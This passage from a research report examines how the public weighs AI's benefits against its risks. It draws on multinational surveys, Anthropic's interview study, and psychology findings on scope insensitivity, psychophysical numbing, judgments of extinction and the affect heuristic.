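It is less clear what dangers people had in mind. Before answering, they read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps, film recommendations, medical research and military uses. Their ratings of personal risk suggest that few were thinking mainly of extinction. For the risk to society, 48.6% chose one of the top two answers, but only 24.1% did for the risk to themselves. Extinction would kill the respondent too, so someone thinking of it should answer both questions similarly. Part of the gap may arise because people often think misfortune is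 more likely to happen to others, or because some expect to die before any catastrophe. But a gap this wide suggests that many were thinking of harms that affect only some people, such as losing a job.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. They were studying support for military AI, but they also asked directly about existential threats and measured general views of AI. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about benefits and four about risks on a scale from 1 to 7. The two sets were kept separate because people may see AI as "both highly beneficial and highly risky", or as neither.

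The table gives the average for each set of statements, followed by the averages for two individual statements: that AI will help humanity deal with existential threats, and that unchecked AI development could pose such threats.

| Country | All benefits | All risks | Helps with existential threats | Could pose existential threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.24 | 4.56 | 5.14 | 4.89 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 5.07 | 4.13 | 5.54 |
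| France | 4.25 | 5.43 | 4.12 | 5.65 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 4.91 | 4.15 | 5.03 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 4.99 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.28 | 4.73 | 5.40 |
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.12 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| United Kingdom | 4.37 | 5.39 | 4.24 | 5.60 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.30 | 4.44 | 5.59 |

Every average is above the midpoint, and China is the only country where the benefits score higher than the risks. The wording probably accounts for part of the difference, because agreeing that unchecked development "could" pose a threat is easier than agreeing that AI "will" help. The German version of the risk statement says "will", and Germany has one of the lower scores on it, though Germans may also be less worried.

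Averages cannot show that individuals saw both sides. Suppose half a country rated the benefits 7 and the risks 3, and the other half did the opposite. Both averages would be 5, the same as if everyone had rated both at 5. If the scale were shifted to start at zero, everyone in the divided country would score 0 on the Griffin index, and everyone in the uniform one would score 4. Jungherr and colleagues have the individual answers needed to tell these cases apart, but their paper concerns military AI and does not count how many people rated both benefits and risks high.

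Jungherr and colleagues found evidence that ratings of AI's risk measure something that ratings of its benefit don't. Among people who saw equal benefit in AI and were alike on the other traits in the study's model, those who saw more risk were slightly more supportive of military AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and therefore think their own country's army needs it. A single scale running from opportunity to risk would make it hard to identify people who think AI is powerful enough to do both great good and great harm.

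In all nine countries, more people gave no rating to the statement about AI's help with existential threats than to the one about the threat from AI. In the United States, 18% did not rate the statement about help, and 11% did not rate the one about the threat. The difference is modest, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if people pictured the large benefits clearly and the large dangers only vaguely.

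Numbing concerns feeling, but ratings of risk and benefit are judgements. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring feeling. They asked 330 Americans to rate their fear of AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "terrified", and their hope on a matching scale that ended at "full of hope". Participants gave these ratings and wrote down their fears and hopes before seeing the opinions of 100 prominent people in AI, so those opinions could not have influenced the ratings. The participants feared above all that AI would get out of control and saw only a few benefits, while the prominent people saw many benefits and put more emphasis on regulation.

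Moreira and colleagues then subtracted each person's fear rating from their hope rating to get a single "hopefulness score". Someone with strong fear and equally strong hope scores zero, as does someone who feels neither, so the score loses a difference that the two separate ratings recorded. The researchers have released their anonymised data, so anyone could count how many of the 330 people rated both fear and hope above 7, for example. That count would test Tristan Harris's claim more directly than any of the published averages.

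### Hope and alarm in 80,508 interviews

*What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by the AI company Anthropic, is the largest attempt to find hope and fear in the same person. Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part over one week in December 2025. Claude conducted the interviews, asking a fixed set of questions and follow-ups that depended on the answers. Other copies of Claude then sorted the responses into categories.

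Anthropic concluded that hope and alarm existed together within each person rather than dividing people into camps. An Israeli lawyer, for example, saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. The researchers examined five benefits, each paired with a matching harm, such as learning with AI and losing the ability to think for oneself. In every pair, people who raised the benefit were more likely than average to raise the harm too. The link was strongest for emotional support, where people who valued AI's support were three times as likely as average to worry about becoming dependent on it.

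Emotional support came up in 16% of interviews and emotional dependence in 12%, but only 22% of people raised at least one of them, so about 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two topics were unrelated, about 2% would have raised both, which means the published percentages agree with the threefold increase. Yet more than 60% of the people who mentioned emotional support did not mention dependence.

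The interviews may also have produced some of the connection. Claude first asked what people would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, and later asked how AI might develop in ways that went against that vision, which invited them to name a danger related to their hope. Anthropic also excluded anyone who skipped the question about concerns, which removed some of the people most likely to have given a one-sided interview.

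Anthropic replies that if the order of the questions were responsible, the link should be about equally strong in all five pairs. Instead, people raised both halves of a pair 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as chance would predict, depending on the pair. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but follow-up questions may still have kept some conversations on one topic for longer. Someone who talks at length about loneliness has more chances to mention both comfort from AI and dependence on it.

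The participants were not a cross-section of the public either. They had found Claude useful enough to keep using it and had chosen to give Anthropic an interview. Claude rated 67% of the interviews as positive about AI overall, whereas half of the Americans in Pew's survey were more concerned than excited. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in portraying the public as valuing AI and worrying about it thoughtfully. The interviews still have some value, because only 11% of participants expressed no concern, even though people with something to gain from AI might be expected to defend it.

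Most concerns were about everyday matters. Unreliable answers came up in 27% of interviews, and jobs and the economy in 22%. Existential risk, which included uncontrollable AI as well as extinction, came up in 6.7%. Only 9.4% of participants said they most wanted a large benefit to society, such as curing disease or ending poverty. So at most 6.7% could have both had that kind of main hope and raised existential risk as a concern.

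People also had more experience of the benefits than of the harms. Of those who said AI helped with learning, 91% had already experienced the benefit, while 46% of those who worried that it weakens thinking had seen this happen. Nobody has experienced a cure for all cancers or human extinction, so evidence about how people balance everyday gains and losses may not carry over to outcomes of that size.

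### Whether people see only one side

Most Americans do not see only one side of AI. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, at most 25% saw a risk to society with no real benefit, and at most 14% saw a benefit with no real risk. It is more plausible that few people see a great deal of both. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, at most 15% called both the cures and the destruction very likely, and the true figure may be much lower.

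Agreement also depends on whether the question supplies the idea. When Jungherr and colleagues showed Americans a statement about existential threats from AI, respondents gave it an average of 5.59 out of 7, the highest of their four risk ratings. In Anthropic's interviews, where people had to think of their own concerns, few mentioned such threats. The samples are very different, and the interviews asked people about their own hopes, which steers them towards personal matters. Still, the contrast suggests that many people accept the danger when someone mentions it but seldom bring it up themselves.

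The weaker form of Harris's claim, that people rarely weigh the two sides together, may still be true, because separate ratings cannot test it. The ratings do show that only a minority of the public would learn something new from being told that AI has both benefits and risks. An explanation of AI adds more if it helps people grasp how large the possible gains and losses are and what it would mean to weigh them against each other.

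## Why very large numbers stop registering

Surveys can show that people accept that AI has both benefits and dangers, but a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't show whether their response keeps growing as the outcome gets larger. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments about refugees, disease, wildlife and charity. Some findings have held up much better than others.

### A curve that flattens

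In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner studied how people notice changes in physical sensations. People notice a change only if it is a large enough percentage of what is already there, so one more candle is obvious in a dark room and invisible in a bright one. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later described many sensations with a power curve:

felt size = k × (actual size)^β

The constant k only sets the unit of measurement, and the exponent β sets the shape of the curve. If β is 1, doubling the actual size doubles the felt size. If β is below 1, each further unit adds less feeling than the one before.

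If β is 0.3, for example, an outcome a hundred times larger feels about four times larger, because 100^0.3 is 3.98. An outcome a thousand times larger feels about eight times larger. The death of all 8 billion people would be 8,000 times as large a loss as the death of one million, but it would feel only about 15 times as bad.

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) cites a study that found an exponent this low. People judged the death tolls of wars, and the best-fitting exponent was 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. But the flattening depends heavily on how the number is presented. When the researchers gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, meaning that people's judgments were almost proportional to the numbers.

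Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a curve of this kind into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose under risk. In the theory, people judge gains and losses from a starting point, and the curves for both flatten farther from that point. A rescue that cuts a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 is therefore on a much steeper part of the curve than one that cuts it from 99,000 to 98,000. With an exponent of 0.3, the first rescue would feel about 19 times as valuable as the second, although each saves 1,000 people.

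When large gains and large losses both flatten, the two errors don't cancel out. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI system has a 90% chance of saving 8 million lives and a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If every life counts equally, the expected gain is 7.2 million lives and the expected loss is 800 million, more than a hundred times as many. Raising each number of lives to the power of 0.3 before multiplying by the probability changes the expected gain to 106 and the expected loss to 94, so the gamble looks slightly favourable.

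Flattening shrinks the perceived size of the larger outcome most, so people decide by probability. In this example, that hides a danger. If the larger and less likely outcome were a benefit, such as a small chance of ending most disease weighed against a near-certain but limited harm, flattening would hide the benefit instead.

### Refugee camps and medical funding

In three experiments for the 1997 paper that named psychophysical numbing, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked people to value lives saved. The experiments therefore apply as directly to AI's promised benefits as to its dangers.

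In the first study, 54 students played an official in a small country who was choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each separately with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, on a scale from −6 to +6 where a positive score favoured the refugees. The programme for the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the larger camp −0.20. When the researchers then asked directly where it was better to save the lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger.

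One sensible reason to prefer the small camp is that water might cause a riot in a crowd too big to share it, but only one student mentioned riots. Another is that survivors might catch the disease again. Seven students mentioned this, but some of them gave it as a reason to help the larger camp.

In the second experiment, 162 participants decided whether to send a plane to a camp, where it could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and chose to send the plane 93% of the time for small camps and 59% for large ones. The researchers had excluded participants who thought the plane would save more people in the smaller camp, since that belief would justify favoring it.

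In the third experiment, 165 participants answered the reverse question: what is the minimum number of lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million from a charity? They answered for diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% demanded that more lives be saved for the deadlier diseases, and their median minimum was 9,000 for the least deadly disease and 100,000 for the deadliest. Another 28% gave the same number for all three, and their median was 100.

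A flattening curve can explain these results, but so can a simpler habit of judging a measure by the share of a problem it solves. In the second experiment, for example, a plane might raise a small camp's supply from 5% of its need to 50%, and a large camp's from 5% to 7%. Participants read such percentages on every page. Both explanations predict that people will undervalue help with a very large problem. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so an AI system that saved 100,000 of them might impress people less than one that ended a rare disease with 100,000 victims.

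In the second part of the third experiment, participants saw all three treatments together, with the number of lives each would save: 10,000 from the smallest disease, 15,000 from the middle one and 20,000 from the largest. Most now ranked the treatments by lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the share of deaths prevented. Judging the options side by side, called joint evaluation, made the effect much smaller than judging each alone, called separate evaluation, but did not remove it.

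### Paying to save birds

The best-known example of scope insensitivity comes from a study that Exxon funded after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. In the legal fight over the spill, Exxon expected the government to estimate the damage by contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the company-funded test of this method.

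Researchers asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were dying. Each person read that the covers would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

| Birds saved | Respondents | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

A hundredfold increase in birds raised the average payment by a tenth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.02. An exponent of 0.3 would have raised it to around $320. In a companion survey, people offered an average of $144 to limit the damage from small oil spills but only $95 to limit the damage from all spills, small and large.

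These answers vary too little with the number of birds for the power curve to be the whole explanation. Many respondents may have named what they usually give to a good cause without valuing the birds at all. People's budgets also limit what they can offer, however much they care. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000 to value each bird equally, and few people have that to spare. Finally, Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, point out that even 200,000 birds were less than 2% of the population. Anyone who thought in proportions would have seen all three losses as negligible.

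The economist Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own valuation of the spill, accepted that surveys can produce answers that barely change with the size of the project. But in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he argued that good survey design generally avoids this. Respondents may give such answers because they misunderstand a vague description, treat a small project as a symbol of a larger one, or doubt that anyone will carry it out. Carson counted more than 30 tests with independent samples, though his opponents had suggested there were few. He also rechecked Kahneman's famous finding that people in Toronto would pay "only slightly" more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Reading the amounts off Kahneman's original graph, he found a difference of about 50%.

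Later evidence favours neither side completely. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies and found that 46% passed a scope test, meaning that people offered more for more of the good. The failure rate rose from 49% before 2001 to 59% afterwards, which suggests that better design was not solving the problem. A study could also pass even if payment grew only slightly with size. The reviewers could calculate how strongly payment grew with size in 21 studies, on a measure equivalent to the exponent β. It was below 0.2 in 12 of them and above 0.5 in only three.

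Carson's point about vague descriptions still applies to AI, since the Yahoo/YouGov poll described the cures and the destruction in a few words each. A respondent who gives both the same answer may be insensitive to scale, or may have had too little information to judge it.

### One victim and many

Stories about individuals seem to move people more than totals do. Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, takes his theme from Mother Teresa: "If I look at the mass I will never act." In the standard experiment, published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

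Rokia's story is more vivid than the statistics, besides being about one person, so this experiment can't show that numbers alone reduce feeling. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov came closer in 2005 by asking some people to contribute to the treatment of one sick child and others to the treatment of a group of eight, with names and photographs in both cases. People gave more for the single child, but when other participants had to choose between the two, they preferred the group. Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported in 2014 that feelings and donations could start to fall with the second child.

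*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* describes a curve that rises ever more slowly, but *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes cases in which compassion declines as the number of victims grows. Such a decline would be a stronger effect than flattening, and no power curve with a positive exponent can produce it. In *Valuing life* (2024), Slovic likewise argues that people protect a life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but value it much less when it is one of many.

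The evidence for this stronger effect is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 effects from studies of identified victims and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman reanalysed those studies and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They then repeated the Rokia experiment with 1,004 participants and, in results published in 2023, found no detectable advantage for the identified child over the statistics. Feldman and other colleagues also failed to reproduce one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments on single victims.

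A photograph of one child may still raise money in some settings, and Lee and Feeley found larger effects when the victim was a child in poverty shown in a picture. But it would be unwise to assume, when explaining attitudes to AI, that one patient saved by a new drug will reliably outweigh a statistic about extinction.

Researchers also disagree about why compassion fades when it does. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested in 2011 that people expect caring about many victims to be a burden, so they suppress their feelings. Their participants read about either one child refugee from Darfur or eight. Compassion was lower for the eight only among those who expected the researchers to ask for a donation. In another experiment, the decline appeared in people who were good at controlling their emotions. This explanation is closer to Lifton's idea of numbing as a defence than to the idea of a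 limit on perception.

If Cameron and Payne are right, numbing should depend on what people think a message requires of them. Someone who thinks that taking an estimate of extinction risk seriously would mean leaving a job or joining a campaign has more reason to suppress a response than someone who reads it out of curiosity. The flattening curve predicts no difference between these two readers.

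### Judging extinction and near-extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than that between the first and second, because only extinction prevents all future generations. He expected most people to disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this prediction with 2,507 people, replacing the wars with an unspecified catastrophe that killed nobody, 80% of people, or everyone.

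Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater. Those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% were counted as judging extinction "uniquely bad". The researchers gave some groups a different version of the question. The table shows the share in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
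|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Every version clearly raised the share except sterility in the US sample, where the increase could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the victims and forget the future. The zebra and sterility versions make the immediate suffering less gripping, and the reminder brings the future back to mind.

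The basic result comes from giving little or no weight to people who have not been born, not from numbing. A person who counts every death equally would also say that the step from nobody dying to 80% dying is greater than the step from 80% to everyone, because it kills four times as many people. Unlike Parfit, this person sets F, the value of later generations in the earlier expected-utility example, to zero or close to it, so clearer numbers for the death toll would not change their answer.

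The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI because it shows that describing a benefit changed how people judged a loss. An earlier part of the research, with 183 Americans, found the same connection without any prompting: the better people expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (correlation 0.51). Promises of an extraordinary future may therefore make AI look more attractive and its danger look graver. Someone who believes those promises but thinks of extinction only as a large number of deaths overlooks the loss of that future, unless reaching it depends on accepting the risk now.

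In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert (2019) calls people's views on extinction relatively unstable, since a few sentences can change the majority view. The exception was a group of 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of these, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad on the basic question.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 Americans for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, but the median respondent said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. In a Chinese sample of 143, the medians were 15% and 40%.

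A further experiment with 1,000 Americans tested whether the high threshold came from not grasping the scale. Half the participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority, then answered the same question for all of humanity. Making this comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, a real but modest response to scale, given that humanity is about 8,000 times the size of the city. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answers when dividing resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, so a message can apparently correct people's sense of scale without changing their decisions.

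Joint evaluation doesn't always favour the larger outcome either. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. A different sample ranked it among eight issues and placed it sixth on average, just behind law and order. People comparing refugee programmes notice the number of lives because that is how the programmes differ, but seeing extinction beside healthcare and poverty draws attention to familiar problems that are hurting people today. The ranks for extinction also varied more than those for any other issue, so the average probably combines people who put it near the top with people who put it last.

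### Small probabilities and fast growth

People respond unevenly to probabilities as well as to sizes. In a 1992 version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman used choices between gambles to estimate how much weight people give to each chance of a loss. Their formula gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 10% chance a weight of about 17%. People therefore overweight small chances but also see too little difference between them, since a tenfold increase in risk raises the weight only about fourfold.

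Strong feelings make this worse. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 if the chance of the shock was 1% and $10 if it was 99%. To avoid a possible loss of $20, the medians were $1 and $18. The students tracked the probability closely when only money was at stake, but they mostly responded to the thought of the shock itself. If people respond to extinction as the students did to the shock, they may react similarly to Hubinger's 10% and to an estimate of 1%, even though that difference could reverse the right decision in this report's earlier calculations.

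Some people treat a small chance as zero. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey sold insurance against unlikely losses. At very low probabilities, some participants offered nothing and others offered far more than the expected loss. Few offers fell in between, so the average described hardly anyone in the group.

Several small chances can also add up to a large one. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between two bets on drawing marbles. One bet paid if they drew at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. The other paid if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance. People consistently preferred the second bet. The danger from AI resembles the first bet, because any one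 of several failures could be enough to cause it. The promised benefits often resemble the second, as with a new drug that has to pass every stage from discovery to approval. Someone who makes this error with AI would tend to underestimate the danger and overestimate the benefit.

People also expect something that multiplies to grow more nearly in a straight line, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed students a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. The answer was about 22,000 if the pattern continued, but around two-thirds of the students gave less than a tenth of that. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases had been growing, and that correcting the error increased support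 for social distancing.

If an AI capability doubles every year, it will be 32 times as great after five years, but a person who extends the first year's increase in a straight line will expect it to be only six times as great. This error makes both cures and dangers seem further off than they are. If the person's response also grows only as size raised to the power 0.3, even the correct figure of 32 will feel like less than three. The two errors need different remedies, because one is in the forecast and the other is in how strongly the person responds to it. A lower forecast may still be reasonable, because exponential growth in a real technology can slow down.

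### From birds and refugees to AI

The best-known application of these findings to human extinction is a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI risk. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Roy-Stang and Davies, that raising a possible death toll from 10 million to 100 million only adds "one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over". He also suspected that extinction triggers a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child start to wonder whether humanity deserves to survive. This second idea differs from numbing, which makes people respond less to each additional death but doesn't make the deaths seem acceptable. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues give it some support. Between 21% and 27% of respondents said that extinction in the next century would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% said it would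 be good.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch compiled a shorter list in 2018, published later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Many famous psychology results had failed to replicate by then, so he chose biases that he thought had held up. They included scope insensitivity, the illusion of control, and people's tendency to think themselves less at risk than others. Critch was writing about developers who misjudge their own systems. He notes that scope insensitivity can make them overestimate a risk as well as underestimate it, and that overestimating risks would mean losing a technology's benefits. The review by Burrows and colleagues only partly supports his choice, because nearly half of its studies found some sensitivity to scope.

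Roy-Stang and Davies extend Yudkowsky's list to the public, developers and policymakers. In their section on scope neglect, they propose experiments but report no new data on AI. For example, researchers could ask people to imagine that a decision lies in the distant past or future, or that somebody else is making it. They cite evidence that people are less sensitive to scale when a decision feels close. If so, people might weigh the numbers better while AI's largest effects still seem remote than they would in an emergency.

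The older findings may not apply unchanged to AI. The experiments on refugee camps and birds varied a number, but most claims about AI contain no number and describe a whole, such as "everyone dies" or "all disease ends". If people judge by proportion, as many did with the refugee camps, these claims should impress them more than "a billion people die" or "half of all disease ends". If their response instead flattens as numbers grow, the difference should be small.

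A third explanation, described in an article published by the British Academy, is that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know about. Most deadly events kill few people, so a rise from 5 deaths to 50 moves a toll past many that people remember, while a rise from 50,000 to 500,000 moves it past hardly any. If this model is right, a medium-sized disaster should shock people more in a country such as the UK, which is unused to mass deaths, than in one where they are more common. Applied to AI, the model implies that a catastrophe killing a billion people and one killing everybody would feel almost equally bad, because both are larger than any event in memory. Benefits greater than any past medical advance would likewise feel almost equally good.

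Neither of the two extinction studies looked at AI on its own. Schubert and colleagues did not say what caused the catastrophe, and Coleman and colleagues listed AI alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. To test numbing about AI directly, researchers could tell separate groups that an AI system might kill a thousand people, a million or everyone, and tell other groups that it might save a thousand, a million or a billion, while holding the probability and the amount of detail constant. If responses leveled off equally for deaths and lives saved as the numbers grew, numbing would explain why people underrate the largest outcomes, but not why some see mainly the benefits and others mainly the dangers.

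## How a feeling about AI colours estimates of both risk and benefit

The affect heuristic could explain why some people expect mostly cures from AI and others mostly disaster. They may like or dislike the technology first, then judge both its benefits and its risks from that feeling.

The research began with surveys about everyday hazards, which from 1978 onwards found that the more beneficial people thought an activity was, the less risky they thought it was. They rated smoking, alcohol and food additives high on risk and low on benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays low on risk and high on benefit. In reality, risk and benefit often rise together. Both safe and dangerous activities can bring great benefits, but societies tend to ban anything dangerous and nearly useless, so the dangerous activities that remain are mostly useful. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the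 inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on how much people liked or disliked each activity.

The argument about bans doesn't cover AI systems that nobody has built yet. Another reason to expect AI's risk and benefit to rise together is that both grow with what the system can do. A model that finds hidden software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Someone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to end most disease therefore has some reason to think it could also do enormous harm.

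### How one feeling produces two estimates

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) named the shortcut and described how it works in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Over a lifetime, people attach good and bad feelings to the images a word brings to mind. A person asked how risky nuclear power is could recall past accidents and estimate how often they happen, but it is much easier to consult their overall feeling about it. If that feeling is bad, the risk seems high. The person consults the same feeling when asked about the benefits, so those seem low.

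In an expected-utility calculation, this shortcut can count a benefit twice. In the earlier example with risk aversion of 2, a tenfold rise in consumption justified an extinction risk of up to 13%, so someone who puts the risk at 15% should turn AI down. Suppose they then read a moving account of the same gains, with no new information about safety, and like AI so much more that the risk now seems closer to 10%. They would now accept AI, although neither the gains nor the evidence about the danger has changed. A frightening story could have the opposite effect by making the danger look larger and the gains smaller.

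### Two experiments and a replication

In the first experiment by Finucane and colleagues, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risk and the benefit to society of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had no time limit. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen and a beep if they were late.

The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on feeling. They also wanted to rule out another explanation, that people asked about risk subtract the benefit and report a net figure. Subtraction takes thought, so if it caused the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, time pressure should weaken that relation.

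The inverse relation between students' ratings of risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. A correlation runs from −1, where one rating always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together. Within each student's own ratings, it averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 10% of the time, or 5% if only differences in the predicted direction count. The difference was larger when the researchers compared students with one another on each item, where the correlations averaged −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 among the hurried students and slightly positive among the others. For mobile phones, however, the inverse relation was stronger among the unhurried students.

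The second experiment tested the idea more directly. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts all described either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The text on the low risk of nuclear power, for instance, covered its accident record and federal inspectors but didn't mention its benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61, and also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02.

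Individual students were less consistent than these averages suggest. Half of the texts changed the rating they were meant to change. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original texts and 1,552 participants, half American and half British. The table shows how much the texts about risk changed ratings of benefit, and the reverse.

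| Text described | Rating it did not discuss | Prediction | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The results supported three of the four predictions, but reading that a technology was not very useful did not make people think it more dangerous. The original experiment also failed to find this effect for two of its three technologies. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such a text may arouse little feeling. Alternatively, people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

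The replication's main results are correlations of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with about −0.75 in the original. Each is calculated from only twelve pairs of group results, one pair for each combination of text and technology. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the shifts in the table, which are at most one point out of ten, give a better idea of the size of the effect than these very large correlations.

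Efendić and colleagues did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so their successful replication adds no direct support to it. They also point out that neither they nor the original team showed that the effect passed from one rating to the other through a change in feeling. People may instead take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, and answer both questions with a general verdict. Efendić reported in 2021 that changing what people recalled affected their judgements of risk more than changing their feelings did. There is therefore good evidence that information about risk shifts estimates of benefit, but weaker evidence that feelings are the reason.

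### Other sources of a negative correlation

Researchers who survey people about AI usually can't change how respondents feel and see whether their estimates of risk and benefit change. They measure the correlation between the two estimates, which can be negative even if respondents aren't using their feelings as a shortcut.

People's estimates of AI's benefit and harm may move in opposite directions because of coherent beliefs, without any influence from feeling. For example, two people might both rate AI's future power at 10 out of 10 but disagree about whether humans will control 90% of it or 10%. If benefit is the power humans control and harm is the rest, the first person will rate benefit at 9 and harm at 1, and the second will rate benefit at 1 and harm at 9. If they instead agreed that humans would control half of AI's power but disagreed about whether that power would be 2 or 10,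 one would rate both benefit and harm at 1 and the other would rate both at 5, so the two estimates would rise together.

If survey answers about AI show an inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit, people may therefore disagree mainly about control. If the relation is positive, they may disagree mainly about power, which is close to the explanation Jungherr and colleagues suggested for their finding on military AI. To separate these beliefs from a general feeling about AI, researchers would have to ask about power and control as well as risk and benefit.

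Averaging can also produce a negative correlation that no individual shows. In this invented example, two people rate three uses of AI from 1 to 7.

| Use of AI | Person A: risk | Person A: benefit | Person B: risk | Person B: benefit | Average risk | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing the news | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

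Across the three uses, the average risk and benefit ratings have a correlation of −1. But within each person's ratings the correlation is +0.5, and for every use, the person who sees more risk also sees more benefit. A researcher who had only the averages would wrongly conclude that both people think of risk and benefit as opposites.

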